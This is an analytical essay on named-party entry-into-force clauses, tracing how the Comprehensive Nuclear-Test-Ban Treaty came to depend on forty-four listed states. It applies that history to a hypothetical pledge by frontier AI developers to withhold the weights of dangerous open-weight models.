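# Named-party entry-into-force lists for pledges by frontier AI developers

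## What an entry-into-force condition is, and what changes when it names the parties

An entry-into-force condition is the rule in an agreement that sets who, or how many, must join before the agreement binds anyone. Most treaties set a number. A few use a named-party list, and every party on it must join. The best-known is Annex 2 of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which lists forty-four states. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), thirty-five have ratified the treaty and nine have not, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The treaty is therefore still not in force, thirty years after it opened for signature.

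AI companies could use the same device in a pledge not to publish their most dangerous models, which would bind none of them until every company on a list had joined. No developer appears to have made such a pledge, and nobody appears to have published a proposal that adapts Annex 2 to companies. Any analysis of how a list would work among developers therefore relies on analogy with the treaties.

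### Signing, ratifying and entering into force

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature by its representative and then ratification. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet establish the state's consent to be bound. Signing expresses a willingness to continue the process and qualifies the state to ratify. It also creates a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the state's final consent.

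A treaty's entry into force is separate from a state's consent to it, and usually no single state controls it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) calls a state that has consented a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Japan has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so it is a contracting State, but no state is a party because the treaty is not in force.

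A treaty's entry-into-force clause applies before the treaty itself is in force. Under Article 24 of the convention, the clause takes effect when the negotiators adopt the text, as do the rules about the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and collects the ratifications. Ratifications can therefore be counted from then on, although the treaty's substantive obligations do not apply until it enters into force. Even before then, a state that has ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

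The convention covers only treaties between states, so a pledge among companies would need another source of legal force, such as contract law. The same sequence can still apply, with a chief executive's public promise corresponding to signature and a binding approval by the company corresponding to ratification.

### What open-release restraint would ask of a company

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, call a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights, modify them and train them further. They avoid the term "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek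 V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the leading ones four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can monitor how people use it, refuse requests, fix faults and switch the model off. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies, which anyone can store and pass on indefinitely. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, since a user with the weights can easily train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model to their own needs. Developers who favour open release accept that it is permanent. Thinking Machines, which publishes its own open-weight models, describes release as irreversible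 in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

Restraint therefore has to come before publication. A company that pledged this restraint would test each model as outsiders will run it, compare the results with an agreed threshold, and withhold the weights of any model that crosses it. It could still sell access to that model and publish safer ones. This is much narrower than a ban on open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that the company has never advocated a ban.

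In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which develops open-weight models, published a policy that sets a roughly similar rule for itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises the policy, which has three tiers. DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It may release a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in the area. A model that matches or beats the strongest one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the top tier, DeepSeek withholds the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin. An ethics committee of at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal and product teams among others, gives the approval, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*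 (刘, 2026) in the business news outlet Yicai.

For a joint pledge, it matters that the policy binds only DeepSeek and that its tiers are relative. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, an unchanged DeepSeek model can drop from the middle tier to the lowest. DeepSeek's restraint therefore depends in part on what other companies release.

### Ten developers

Restraint burdens some companies more than others. A promise not to publish dangerous model weights changes little for a developer that never publishes weights, but a developer whose customers and reputation come from open releases may give up a large part of its business by making it.

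Suppose there are ten frontier developers, A to J, all able to train models at or near the highest capability of the day. A to I each lose 1 by restraining themselves, while J loses 5 because its business depends on open releases. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 3 in safety because nobody has put a dangerous model into general circulation. In the simplest version, nobody gains unless all ten take part, since one release would make the capability available to everyone.

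With all ten restrained, A to I each have a net gain of 3 − 1 = 2, while J has a net loss, 3 − 5 = −2. The group as a whole gains 30 and loses 9 + 5 = 14, a surplus of 16, so the pledge greatly benefits the ten together but leaves J worse off.

The figures are invented, and the real gain would probably not be all-or-nothing, since nine careful developers might at least achieve some months of delay. But the example is relevant to the choice of condition because the developer with the most to lose is also one whose absence would spoil the result.

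### Four families of condition

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty with no entry-into-force clause takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented. This default works like a list that names every negotiating state. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, notes that the default has never applied to any of the more than 500 treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get. Negotiators write their own conditions instead, most of which fall into four types.

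The simplest entry-into-force condition is a required number of ratifications. According to *Article XXI Entry into Force* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the convention was to enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, whichever states those were, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature.

A second type of condition sets a number of ratifications and also names a few parties that must ratify. Under the 1968 text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the treaty could enter into force only after its three depositaries (the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States) and forty other signatories had ratified it.

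Other agreements set both a minimum number of parties and a minimum share of the problem that those parties must account for. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept both figures but measured the share against global greenhouse gas emissions.

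Another kind of condition requires every party on a named list, as in the test ban. Such a list can be short. The partial test ban of 1963 required only the three states that had negotiated it, and it was in force three months after signature, according to a history of the later test-ban talks by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

According to the United Nations handbook, drafters name required parties or set a required share because the agreement would be pointless without certain participants, though such requirements normally delay entry into force. Anyone can check whether the parties on a list have joined, but somebody has to measure a share. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, required ratification by states with two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, but did not define "estimated global consumption". The Secretary-General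 had to get the parties to confirm that they had reached the threshold before announcing entry into force.

### Who has a veto

A group of members is sufficient if their joining is enough to bring the agreement into force. A party has a veto if it belongs to every sufficient group. Equivalently, a party has a veto if the agreement cannot enter into force without it, even when everyone else has joined.

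Some entry-into-force conditions set only a number, requiring any *k* of *n* eligible parties. If *k* is less than *n*, no single party has a veto, because the other *n* − 1 are enough to trigger the agreement. If *k* = *n*, every party has a veto, just as if the condition had named them all.

With a complete list, each listed party has a veto, because the condition cannot be met without it, however many others join. Unlisted parties have no veto. In the mixed families, some parties may have a veto while others do not. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the three depositaries each had one. Under a 55 per cent share, a party has a veto if it accounts for more than 45 per cent of the total, because the rest then cannot reach 55 per cent. Two parties that together exceed 45 per cent can block jointly even if neither can do so alone.

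Applied to the ten developers, with downloads of open-weight models as an assumed measure of the share, the four families give these results:

| Condition | Developers with a veto | Can the pledge start without J? |
|---|---|---|
| Any seven of the ten | None | Yes |
| A, B and C, plus any four others | A, B and C | Yes |
| Any seven with at least 55% of downloads | Any developer with more than 45% | Only if J has 45% or less |
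| All ten by name | All ten | No |

In the third row, J depends on open releases and may well account for a large share of all downloads. If it does, it would have a veto even though no clause mentions it.

A named party can veto the pledge by not joining, without a vote or formal objection, so a slow company blocks it as effectively as a hostile one.

### A specimen clause

A developers' pledge with a complete list could be very short. The following draft is an illustration, with Article XIV of the test ban as its model:

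> 1. No member shall publish the weights of a model that the agreed tests place above the release line.
>
> 2. Any AI developer may sign this pledge. A signatory consents to be bound when its board approves the pledge and deposits that approval with the Depositary.
>
> 3. This pledge enters into force thirty days after every developer in the Annex has deposited its approval. Before that day, paragraph 1 binds no one.
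>
> 4. A developer that deposits its approval after entry into force becomes a member thirty days later.
>
> Annex: A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J.

Under paragraph 3, if J stays out, the other nine have no obligations, even if all of them have signed and approved. The thirty-day wait is shorter than the one in the model. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) sets a wait of 180 days after the last required ratification. When open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, a wait that long could use up most of the lead the pledge was meant to protect.

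The draft contains no waiver, a clause that would let those who have joined go ahead without a missing party. Like Article XIV, it also provides for only one check of membership. A listed developer could therefore join, bring the pledge into force for the other nine and later withdraw, and nothing in paragraph 3 would release the nine.

### Names that start a pledge and names that it binds

The Annex in the specimen determines when the pledge begins, not whom it binds. An eleventh developer, K, could sign and approve the pledge, and from entry into force K would have the same obligations as A, even though the pledge could enter into force without K. The test ban treaty works the same way. Any state may join, and the list of forty-four affects only when the treaty enters into force. A separate list, Annex 1, groups states by region to allocate seats on the treaty's Executive Council and has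 no bearing on entry into force.

Some agreements name parties in order to bind them. The Food Aid Convention of 1999, which the United Nations handbook reproduces in part, lists eight members and a yearly aid commitment for each, from 30,000 tonnes of wheat equivalent for Norway to 2.5 million for the United States. A separate clause made entry into force depend on members with 75 per cent of the total commitments. By tonnage, the United States held about 51 per cent of the total and the European Community about 27 per cent, so they were the only members that could each block entry into force.

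A list of signatories only records which companies have signed, and nothing depends on its length. Under the specimen clause, a company could sign, collect the good publicity and remain free to publish whatever it liked until the Annex was complete. Companies add themselves to a list of signatories by signing, but the drafters write the Annex. J's name in the Annex therefore means only that the drafters were unwilling to begin without J, not that J has agreed to anything.

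## How the nuclear test ban came to depend on forty-four named states

Before the other negotiators drew up the list of forty-four states in Annex 2, India's government told them that it could not accept the treaty as it stood. They included India anyway, despite warnings from diplomats and outside experts that this could delay the test ban for years. Rebecca Johnson explains how this happened in her history of the talks, which UNIDIR published in 2009.

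The talks took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body that decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. They ran from January 1994 to August 1996, with 38 members taking part for most of that time and 61 from June 1996. Article I of the treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), commits each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose.

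Eight states had the most to give up under a test ban. Five were the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear capabilities and had stayed outside that treaty. Most other states had already promised, under that treaty or a regional one, not to make nuclear weapons.

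For two years hardly anyone worked seriously on the test ban's entry-into-force clause. Negotiators had settled the same clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention without much trouble near the end of the talks, and delegates expected to do so again. When they saw in June 1996 that the clause might wreck the treaty, they had only weeks left before their deadline.

### A number or a list

Most delegations wanted the treaty to enter into force after a set number of ratifications from any states. Australia and Indonesia suggested sixty. Japan preferred thirty, reasoning that governments could then press the remaining states to join a treaty that was already in force. Australia also argued that a simple number would prevent one state's politics from delaying the treaty for everyone else. A 1993 Swedish draft required forty ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states, and the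 United States regarded ratification by those five as the minimum requirement.

Russia, Britain, France and, somewhat later, China wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan as well. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that requiring only a number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries Britain thought necessary would join. He was right, since sixty ratifications could all come from states that had never considered testing. Johnson responds with the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970 without China and France. Both stayed out until 1992, but the treaty had 189 members by the end of 2008. She thinks it would probably never have taken effect if its drafters had required ratification by every state that had nuclear capabilities in 1968.

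At first the states that wanted a list avoided naming the countries they had in mind, because listing India, Israel and Pakistan alongside the five recognised nuclear powers might seem to grant them the same status. They therefore looked for a neutral criterion that all eight would meet. Russia proposed requiring sixty-five ratifications, including those of every state that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged to have nuclear reactors or research programmes. Britain proposed requiring ratification by every member of the Conference on Disarmament. Weston argued that if all the members had agreed to a text, it was reasonable to expect them all to ratify it.

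Israel was not yet a member, so the British criterion depended on a planned enlargement of the conference. When that stalled later in 1994, Britain and France moved towards the Russian criterion, while China proposed combining the two. By March 1995 delegates had several draft lists, including one of 68 states. Other governments suggested ways for the treaty to take effect without a listed state's ratification, such as waivers and provisional application, but these never replaced the list.

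India hardened its position in January 1996, proposing that the treaty enter into force only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban without such a timetable would freeze nuclear development at different levels and so preserve the advantage of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### Eight names, then thirty-seven, then forty-four

On 4 March 1996 the British delegation floated an idea that it called a "non-proposal" and never formally tabled. The list would consist of the states on the IAEA's reactor list that had no treaty obligation not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, a formula aimed at exactly the eight.

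Few delegations liked the eight-state formula. Some states without nuclear weapons objected to giving the eight a veto. Japan and South Africa feared that the formula would legitimise India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers and undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt and other Arab states objected to anything that might legitimise Israel's nuclear status, and some of the five recognised nuclear powers disliked sharing their special status. Israel was willing to appear on a list of more than forty states with nuclear capabilities, but a list of eight would have removed the ambiguity it maintains about its arsenal. India complained that the formula singled it out. Pakistan put the British wording into the working text, which other delegations took as a move in its rivalry with India.

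The objections were as much about status as about the veto. The list was so short that naming a state amounted to a public judgement about it. A developers' annex could raise the same difficulty, since some companies might welcome being named as a frontier developer and others might resent being named as a danger.

The chair of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, tried a different criterion in his first draft treaty on 28 May. His clause named the thirty-seven states that were due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory for the treaty's monitoring system. Britain argued that agreeing to host a facility already showed some commitment to the treaty. Ramaker chose the formula partly because no delegation had formally proposed it, hoping that nobody would feel bound to defend or attack it. According to Johnson, he meant it as a placeholder that would push delegates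 towards something more workable.

It had the opposite effect. Mexico objected that the list gave a veto to small states that had not taken part in the talks. The scientists who had planned the network for global coverage did not want a dispute about entry into force to disrupt it. Two more countries added stations soon afterwards, so the list no longer matched its own criterion. India called the tactics coercive and withdrew all its stations from the network on 26 June.

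India had been cooperating on verification, but the attempt to treat that cooperation as a commitment ended it. Johnson considers this a serious loss, since the shared work might in time have drawn India towards the treaty. The same could happen if an annex listed the AI developers that already share safety tests or incident reports, because a company could stop sharing to stay off the list.

Ramaker could not easily take his placeholder back. Russia's ambassador announced that Russia was satisfied with the clause and regarded it as final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. On 28 June he kept the strict rule but changed the names. A state went on the new list if it met two tests:

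- It was a participating member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, the day after the enlargement.
- It appeared in the IAEA's 1995 list of states with research reactors or its 1996 list of states with power reactors.

Forty-four states met both tests. All eight were among them, so the treaty could name India and Israel without describing them as anything more than states with reactors. The word "participating" excluded Yugoslavia, which the conference had barred from its work during the wars of its break-up. It also excluded Iraq. The United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

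The negotiators therefore understood that a place on the list gave a state a veto, and they denied one to a government they expected to exploit it. But they included India, which had announced eight days before the list of forty-four appeared that it could not subscribe to the treaty as it then stood. Annex 2 also made the list permanent for practical purposes, so a state does not gain a veto by building its first reactor or lose one by closing its last.

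Article XIV's only provision for dealing with delay is a conference, which the states that have ratified can call if the treaty is not in force three years after opening for signature. The conference decides on measures to speed up ratification. India worried that "measures" might mean sanctions, and Ramaker stated on the record that it did not. He also confirmed that the article placed no legal obligation on a state outside the treaty, even if entry into force depended on that state.

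### India's refusal and the vote in New York

India had called for a test ban since 1954, under Jawaharlal Nehru. By 1996 its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, was arguing that the draft banned only explosions, so the nuclear-weapon states could keep improving their arsenals by computer simulation. Johnson believes that India also used this disarmament argument to keep its own nuclear option open. According to later reports, Atal Bihari Vajpayee authorised nuclear tests as soon as he became prime minister that May, but lost a vote of confidence after twelve days, before the tests could take place.

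On 20 June Ghose told the conference that India would accept no language affecting its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. The list left that right formally intact, as Ramaker later confirmed, but India's refusal would now keep the treaty from binding any state.

The last chance to change the clause may have been an evening meeting on 26 June. Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony and would not be bullied. The moderator, Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, then asked each delegation whether it could accept the clause in the May draft. Delegates seem to have thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India said no, although several others said they would have preferred something more flexible. The strict condition therefore stayed in the draft, even though a majority favoured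 a looser one.

On 8 August Ghose proposed requiring sixty-five ratifications from any states, and apparently dropped the link to a disarmament timetable. She warned that India would block the treaty if the entry-into-force clause still included India. The United States and Russia had by then agreed to treat the June text as closed, fearing that further bargaining would undo what had been agreed. But they reopened it for China, which wanted on-site inspections to be harder to approve, and this added to India's sense of grievance.

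India carried out its threat and refused consensus on the treaty. On 22 August, with Iran's support, it also blocked the conference from sending the United Nations a procedural report that did not contain the treaty text. To get around this, the Belgian ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask the conference to issue the draft treaty as an official document, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia then put that document before the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against. Ghose declared that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained Article XIV.

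India therefore had two vetoes. The first came from the rules of the conference in Geneva, and the majority got around it by moving to another forum. The second comes from Article XIV, and a change of forum cannot remove it because the majority adopted that article with the rest of the text.

### Whether the treaty needed the strict clause

In a parliamentary answer in June 1996, the British government argued that the test ban would be fully effective against the spread of nuclear weapons only if its parties included the five nuclear-weapon states and every other nuclear-capable state that no existing agreement prevented from testing. Weston also argued that a strict clause would persuade Pakistan to sign by assuring it that it would not be bound before India, and that India would then join because it would hate to be alone outside the treaty.

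George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asian nuclear politics, argued the opposite in a memo he circulated the same month. He warned that making India's ratification decisive would turn the treaty into a highly contentious issue in Indian politics, and that requiring India to join was self-defeating if it was unlikely to do so. He recommended a text that left India room to sign later.

Perkovich was right, at least about Pakistan. Pakistan voted for the treaty in New York but would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which delegates understood to mean until India signed. It could have ratified knowing that the ban would not apply until India had ratified too. Britain had designed that assurance for Pakistan, but it was not enough to bring Pakistan in. In May 1998 India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

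Johnson concludes that Russia, China and Britain would probably not have rejected a treaty with a slightly less rigid clause. Her evidence varies in strength but is fairly direct for Britain. After President Clinton raised the matter with Prime Minister Major at the Lyon summit in late June, the British government told Weston to be more flexible, but too late to change anything. For Russia she relies on a former American official, who recalled a memo from Moscow proposing that the five conclude a treaty among themselves if the Geneva negotiations missed their deadline. If the memo existed, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan. Ramaker did not know of the memo, and China and Russia had told him that they would not negotiate on any draft without a strict clause.

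China's case is the least certain. Its ambassador called on-site inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions make-or-break issues, but never called the list one. China made significant concessions on both issues, which suggests it might have conceded on the list too. However, the United States took China's position seriously at the time.

A looser clause would not necessarily have brought the treaty into force. Sweden's draft and the American minimum both required ratification by all five nuclear-weapon states, and the United States and China have never ratified. If every state had behaved as it did, the treaty would still not be in force under either clause. A clause requiring ratification by any sixty or sixty-five states would have brought it into force long ago.

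States might also have behaved differently if the treaty had required only a set number of ratifications. In April 1997 the Clinton administration overcame Senate opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention partly by arguing that the United States would lose posts and influence if the convention took effect without it. Nobody could use that argument for the test ban, because it cannot take effect without the United States. In Britain's defence, a treaty in force among sixty willing states would have given inspectors no right to enter the states most likely to test. But it would have had a working organisation, a legal ban and some prospect of drawing the others in.

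### Thirty years of ratifications

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. The most recent was Tonga, which signed and ratified it on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Only 35 of the ratifications count towards entry into force, because the other 144 came from states outside Annex 2.

The number of Annex 2 states that have ratified the treaty is the same as in early 2009, because Indonesia has since ratified and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Indonesia ratified on 6 February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021), and no other state on the list has done so since. Russia's parliament voted to withdraw in October 2023, and President Putin completed the withdrawal in November, citing the United States' failure to ratify,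 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) add in *Nuclear Testing* that Russia remains a signatory and has kept the national laws that implement the treaty.

The number of ratifications can therefore fall as well as rise before an agreement enters into force. A long wait gives parties that have already ratified time to change their minds or their governments. The specimen clause for AI developers has the same weakness, because it would not stop a company from withdrawing its approval while the others waited for the last company on the list to approve.

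The nine missing states have different reasons, and for several of them the reason is another missing state. The table below combines UNIDIR's 2009 account with what governments have said or done since.

| State | Signed | What appears to hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999; the government said in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification |
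| China | Yes | Officially, its legislature is still deliberating; it seems to be waiting for the United States and perhaps India |
| Russia | Yes | It ratified in 2000 and withdrew in 2023 over American non-ratification |
| Israel | Yes | It worries about intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as Dimona |
| Egypt | Yes | It seems to be waiting for Israel and perhaps Iran |
| Iran | Yes | The absence of Israel, Egypt and the United States gives it cover |
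| India | No | It regards the treaty as discriminatory |
| Pakistan | No | It has said that it will join when India does |
| North Korea | No | It has carried out six nuclear tests since 2006 |

Most of these explanations are outsiders' inferences, because few governments admit that they are waiting for a rival to ratify. China's official explanation has hardly changed in years. Still, the explanations suggest why Johnson thought the United States and India were politically decisive. If either ratified, others might follow, whereas ratification by Egypt or Pakistan alone would probably not lead any other state to ratify. She pointed out that France and Britain had ratified together in 1998, and suggested that India and Pakistan might do the same.

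Neither the United States nor India has ratified the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, largely on party lines. In 2007 and 2008 the United States negotiated a far-reaching agreement on civil nuclear trade with India without asking it to sign the test ban, though several of India's potential suppliers strongly supported the treaty. Johnson warned that the deal had also made Pakistan harder to win over, because its leaders resented being denied the same benefits and might now demand concessions of their own. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that in 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

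### The threats to test again

The threats of 2025 and 2026 come mainly from states that have signed but not ratified the treaty. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, describe the confusion that followed. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear warheads, and it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or trials of missiles and other delivery systems. Later statements by the vice-president and the secretary of defense did not clarify what he meant.

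In February 2026 American officials went further and accused both Russia and China of secret tests. They alleged that Russia had carried out very small experiments that release nuclear energy, and that China had set off an explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 in a large underground chamber, which muffles the seismic signal. China denied the accusation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, a Chinese spokesman urged the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium.

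Russia says it will match what other states do. In November 2025, Putin said that Russia did not plan to depart from its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. In September 2026, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (Захарова, 2026), published on the state broadcaster's news site.

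No signatory had openly resumed testing by October 2026. That month, Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. He warned in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that an American test would probably set off a chain of tests by other states.

### What works without entry into force

There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Testing has nearly stopped even though the treaty is not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three Annex 2 states that have never signed the treaty, conducted every declared test since it opened for signature.

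It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. States that meant to test had good reason not to sign, so the difference between signatories and the rest may reflect what those states already intended. The end of the Cold War and better computer simulation also made testing less useful to the older nuclear powers. Still, the treaty has produced at least four things without being in force, the most substantial of which is the monitoring network.

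The network belongs to the CTBTO, the organisation that the signatories set up in Vienna to prepare for entry into force. It monitors the ground, sea and air for waves from explosions, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026, 307 of a planned 337 facilities were certified and working. The network can detect an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly three per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026).

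When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, in October 2006, the monitoring network was only about 60 per cent complete. More than twenty of its stations recorded the tremor, and signatories had an automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude within two hours. The explosion was smaller than one kilotonne, the size the network's designers had used as their baseline. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, some 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear fission produces. Wind calculations traced the gas back to North Korea, confirming that the explosion had been nuclear.

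States can benefit from the network without ratifying. Indonesia arranged to receive its data for tsunami warnings in 2008, more than three years before ratifying. This openness saves lives, but it also means that a state gives up little by staying out. Johnson raised the possibility of one day denying these civil benefits to states that hold up entry into force. The organisation also depends on continuing payments. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reported that funding problems threatened monitoring.

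The states' own moratoria do more than the treaty to directly prevent tests. All five nuclear-weapon states have had one since the 1990s, India and Pakistan since 1998, and North Korea announced one in 2018. China began its moratorium on 30 July 1996, the day after its last test, which relieved delegates who had feared it would keep testing until the treaty took effect. But each government adopted its moratorium on its own and can legally end it without notice, just as DeepSeek can end its policy on releasing model weights.

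Signatories also have a duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which presumably rules out testing. A state that has signed but not ratified can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States said in 2025 that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, which seems to fall just short of that. A state that has ratified could argue that the duty has lapsed because thirty years is an undue delay in the treaty's entry into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so they do not have this duty.

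Article XIV conferences have met every two years since 1999. They keep the subject on diplomats' agendas, and in 2003 the ratifying states appointed Ramaker as their special representative to persuade the rest. The conferences cannot waive a required ratification or penalise a state for withholding it, and the United States boycotted them under George W. Bush. In the final declaration of the 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participants regretted that the remaining Annex 2 states had made no further progress "for many years".

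None of these arrangements provides on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, a party that suspects a test can request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council agree. The organisation already has the methods and equipment. In September 2008 it flew about forty inspectors and some fifty tonnes of equipment to the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where they spent four weeks practising how to investigate a suspicious tremor in a fictional country. But until the treaty enters into force, the organisation has no right to enter any state's territory.

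The accusation against China has exposed this gap. On 6 February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, stated that the network had detected nothing on the day in question with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited that statement in China's defence, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Eleven days later Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes. Nobody could say with confidence from that data alone what had caused them.

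The treaty provides for formal consultation between states about such an event, and for an inspection if that fails, but neither is available until the treaty enters into force. Kimball proposes that the nuclear-armed states adopt voluntary transparency measures at their old test sites until then, an idea that civil-society groups first put to an Article XIV conference in 2005. An inspection at Lop Nur would find less now than in 2020. It would also require both the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which denies it, to ratify the treaty.

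## Why name developers: a pledge is worth little if a capable rival stays out

The British and Russian case for naming particular states in the test ban also applies to AI developers. It is stronger for developers in one respect, because one company's open release gives the model to everyone who downloads it, while a nuclear test does not give anyone else a bomb.

The argument for naming developers has three premises:

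1. Once one developer publishes the weights of a model at a given level of capability, the other developers' restraint at that level achieves nothing.
2. A plain number of signatures can come from developers that were never going to publish such a model.
3. No developer wants a pledge to bind it while a capable rival remains free to publish.

The conclusion is that the pledge should bind nobody until every developer whose release would spoil it has joined.

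Premise 1 rests mostly on how open release works. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Releasing the cautious company's equivalent would then add little danger, so withholding it costs money and protects hardly anyone. Similarly, Amodei says in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights that safety tests before release would have to be global to be effective, and would need even the Chinese Communist Party's agreement.

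The specimen clause lets any AI developer sign, so if the pledge took effect after any seven approvals, seven start-ups with no prospect of training a dangerous model could bring it into force. This is the loophole that Premise 2 describes. Counting only approvals from A to J would not close it, since seven companies that never publish weights could still approve the pledge while J went on publishing. The pledge would then be in force without changing what any company does. Something similar happened with governments at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its declaration had 64 signatories but, as Özcan and colleagues note, not the United States or the United Kingdom.

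A list closes this loophole only if it names the companies that would otherwise publish their weights. An annex of ten companies that all keep their weights private would be no better than requiring a set number of signatories.

Some testimony from inside the companies supports premise 3, but only loosely. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The support is loose because the petition is about the pace of development, and a company can keep its weights private without slowing down.

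### What signing costs with and without the condition

In the ten-developer example, A loses 1 by restraining itself and gains 3 in safety if all ten do the same. If A restrains itself unconditionally and another developer publishes, A loses 1 and gains nothing. Signing a pledge that lists all ten avoids this loss, because the pledge never takes effect if another developer stays out.

| A's choice | All nine others take part | At least one does not |
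|---|---|---|
| Restrain without a condition | 2 | −1 |
| Sign the pledge with the list | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Without the condition, A has to guess what the others will do. If *p* is the probability that all nine of them hold back, A's expected result from restraint is 3*p* − 1, which is positive only if *p* is more than one third. If the nine companies decide independently and are equally reliable, A must think each one at least 88.5 per cent likely to hold back.

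With the condition, A's expected result is 2*p*, which is never negative, so A does not need to trust its rivals or even think they will probably join. A conditional pledge gives this assurance to all nine developers whose cost is 1, but not to J, which gets 0 or −2 by signing and so would want something in return.

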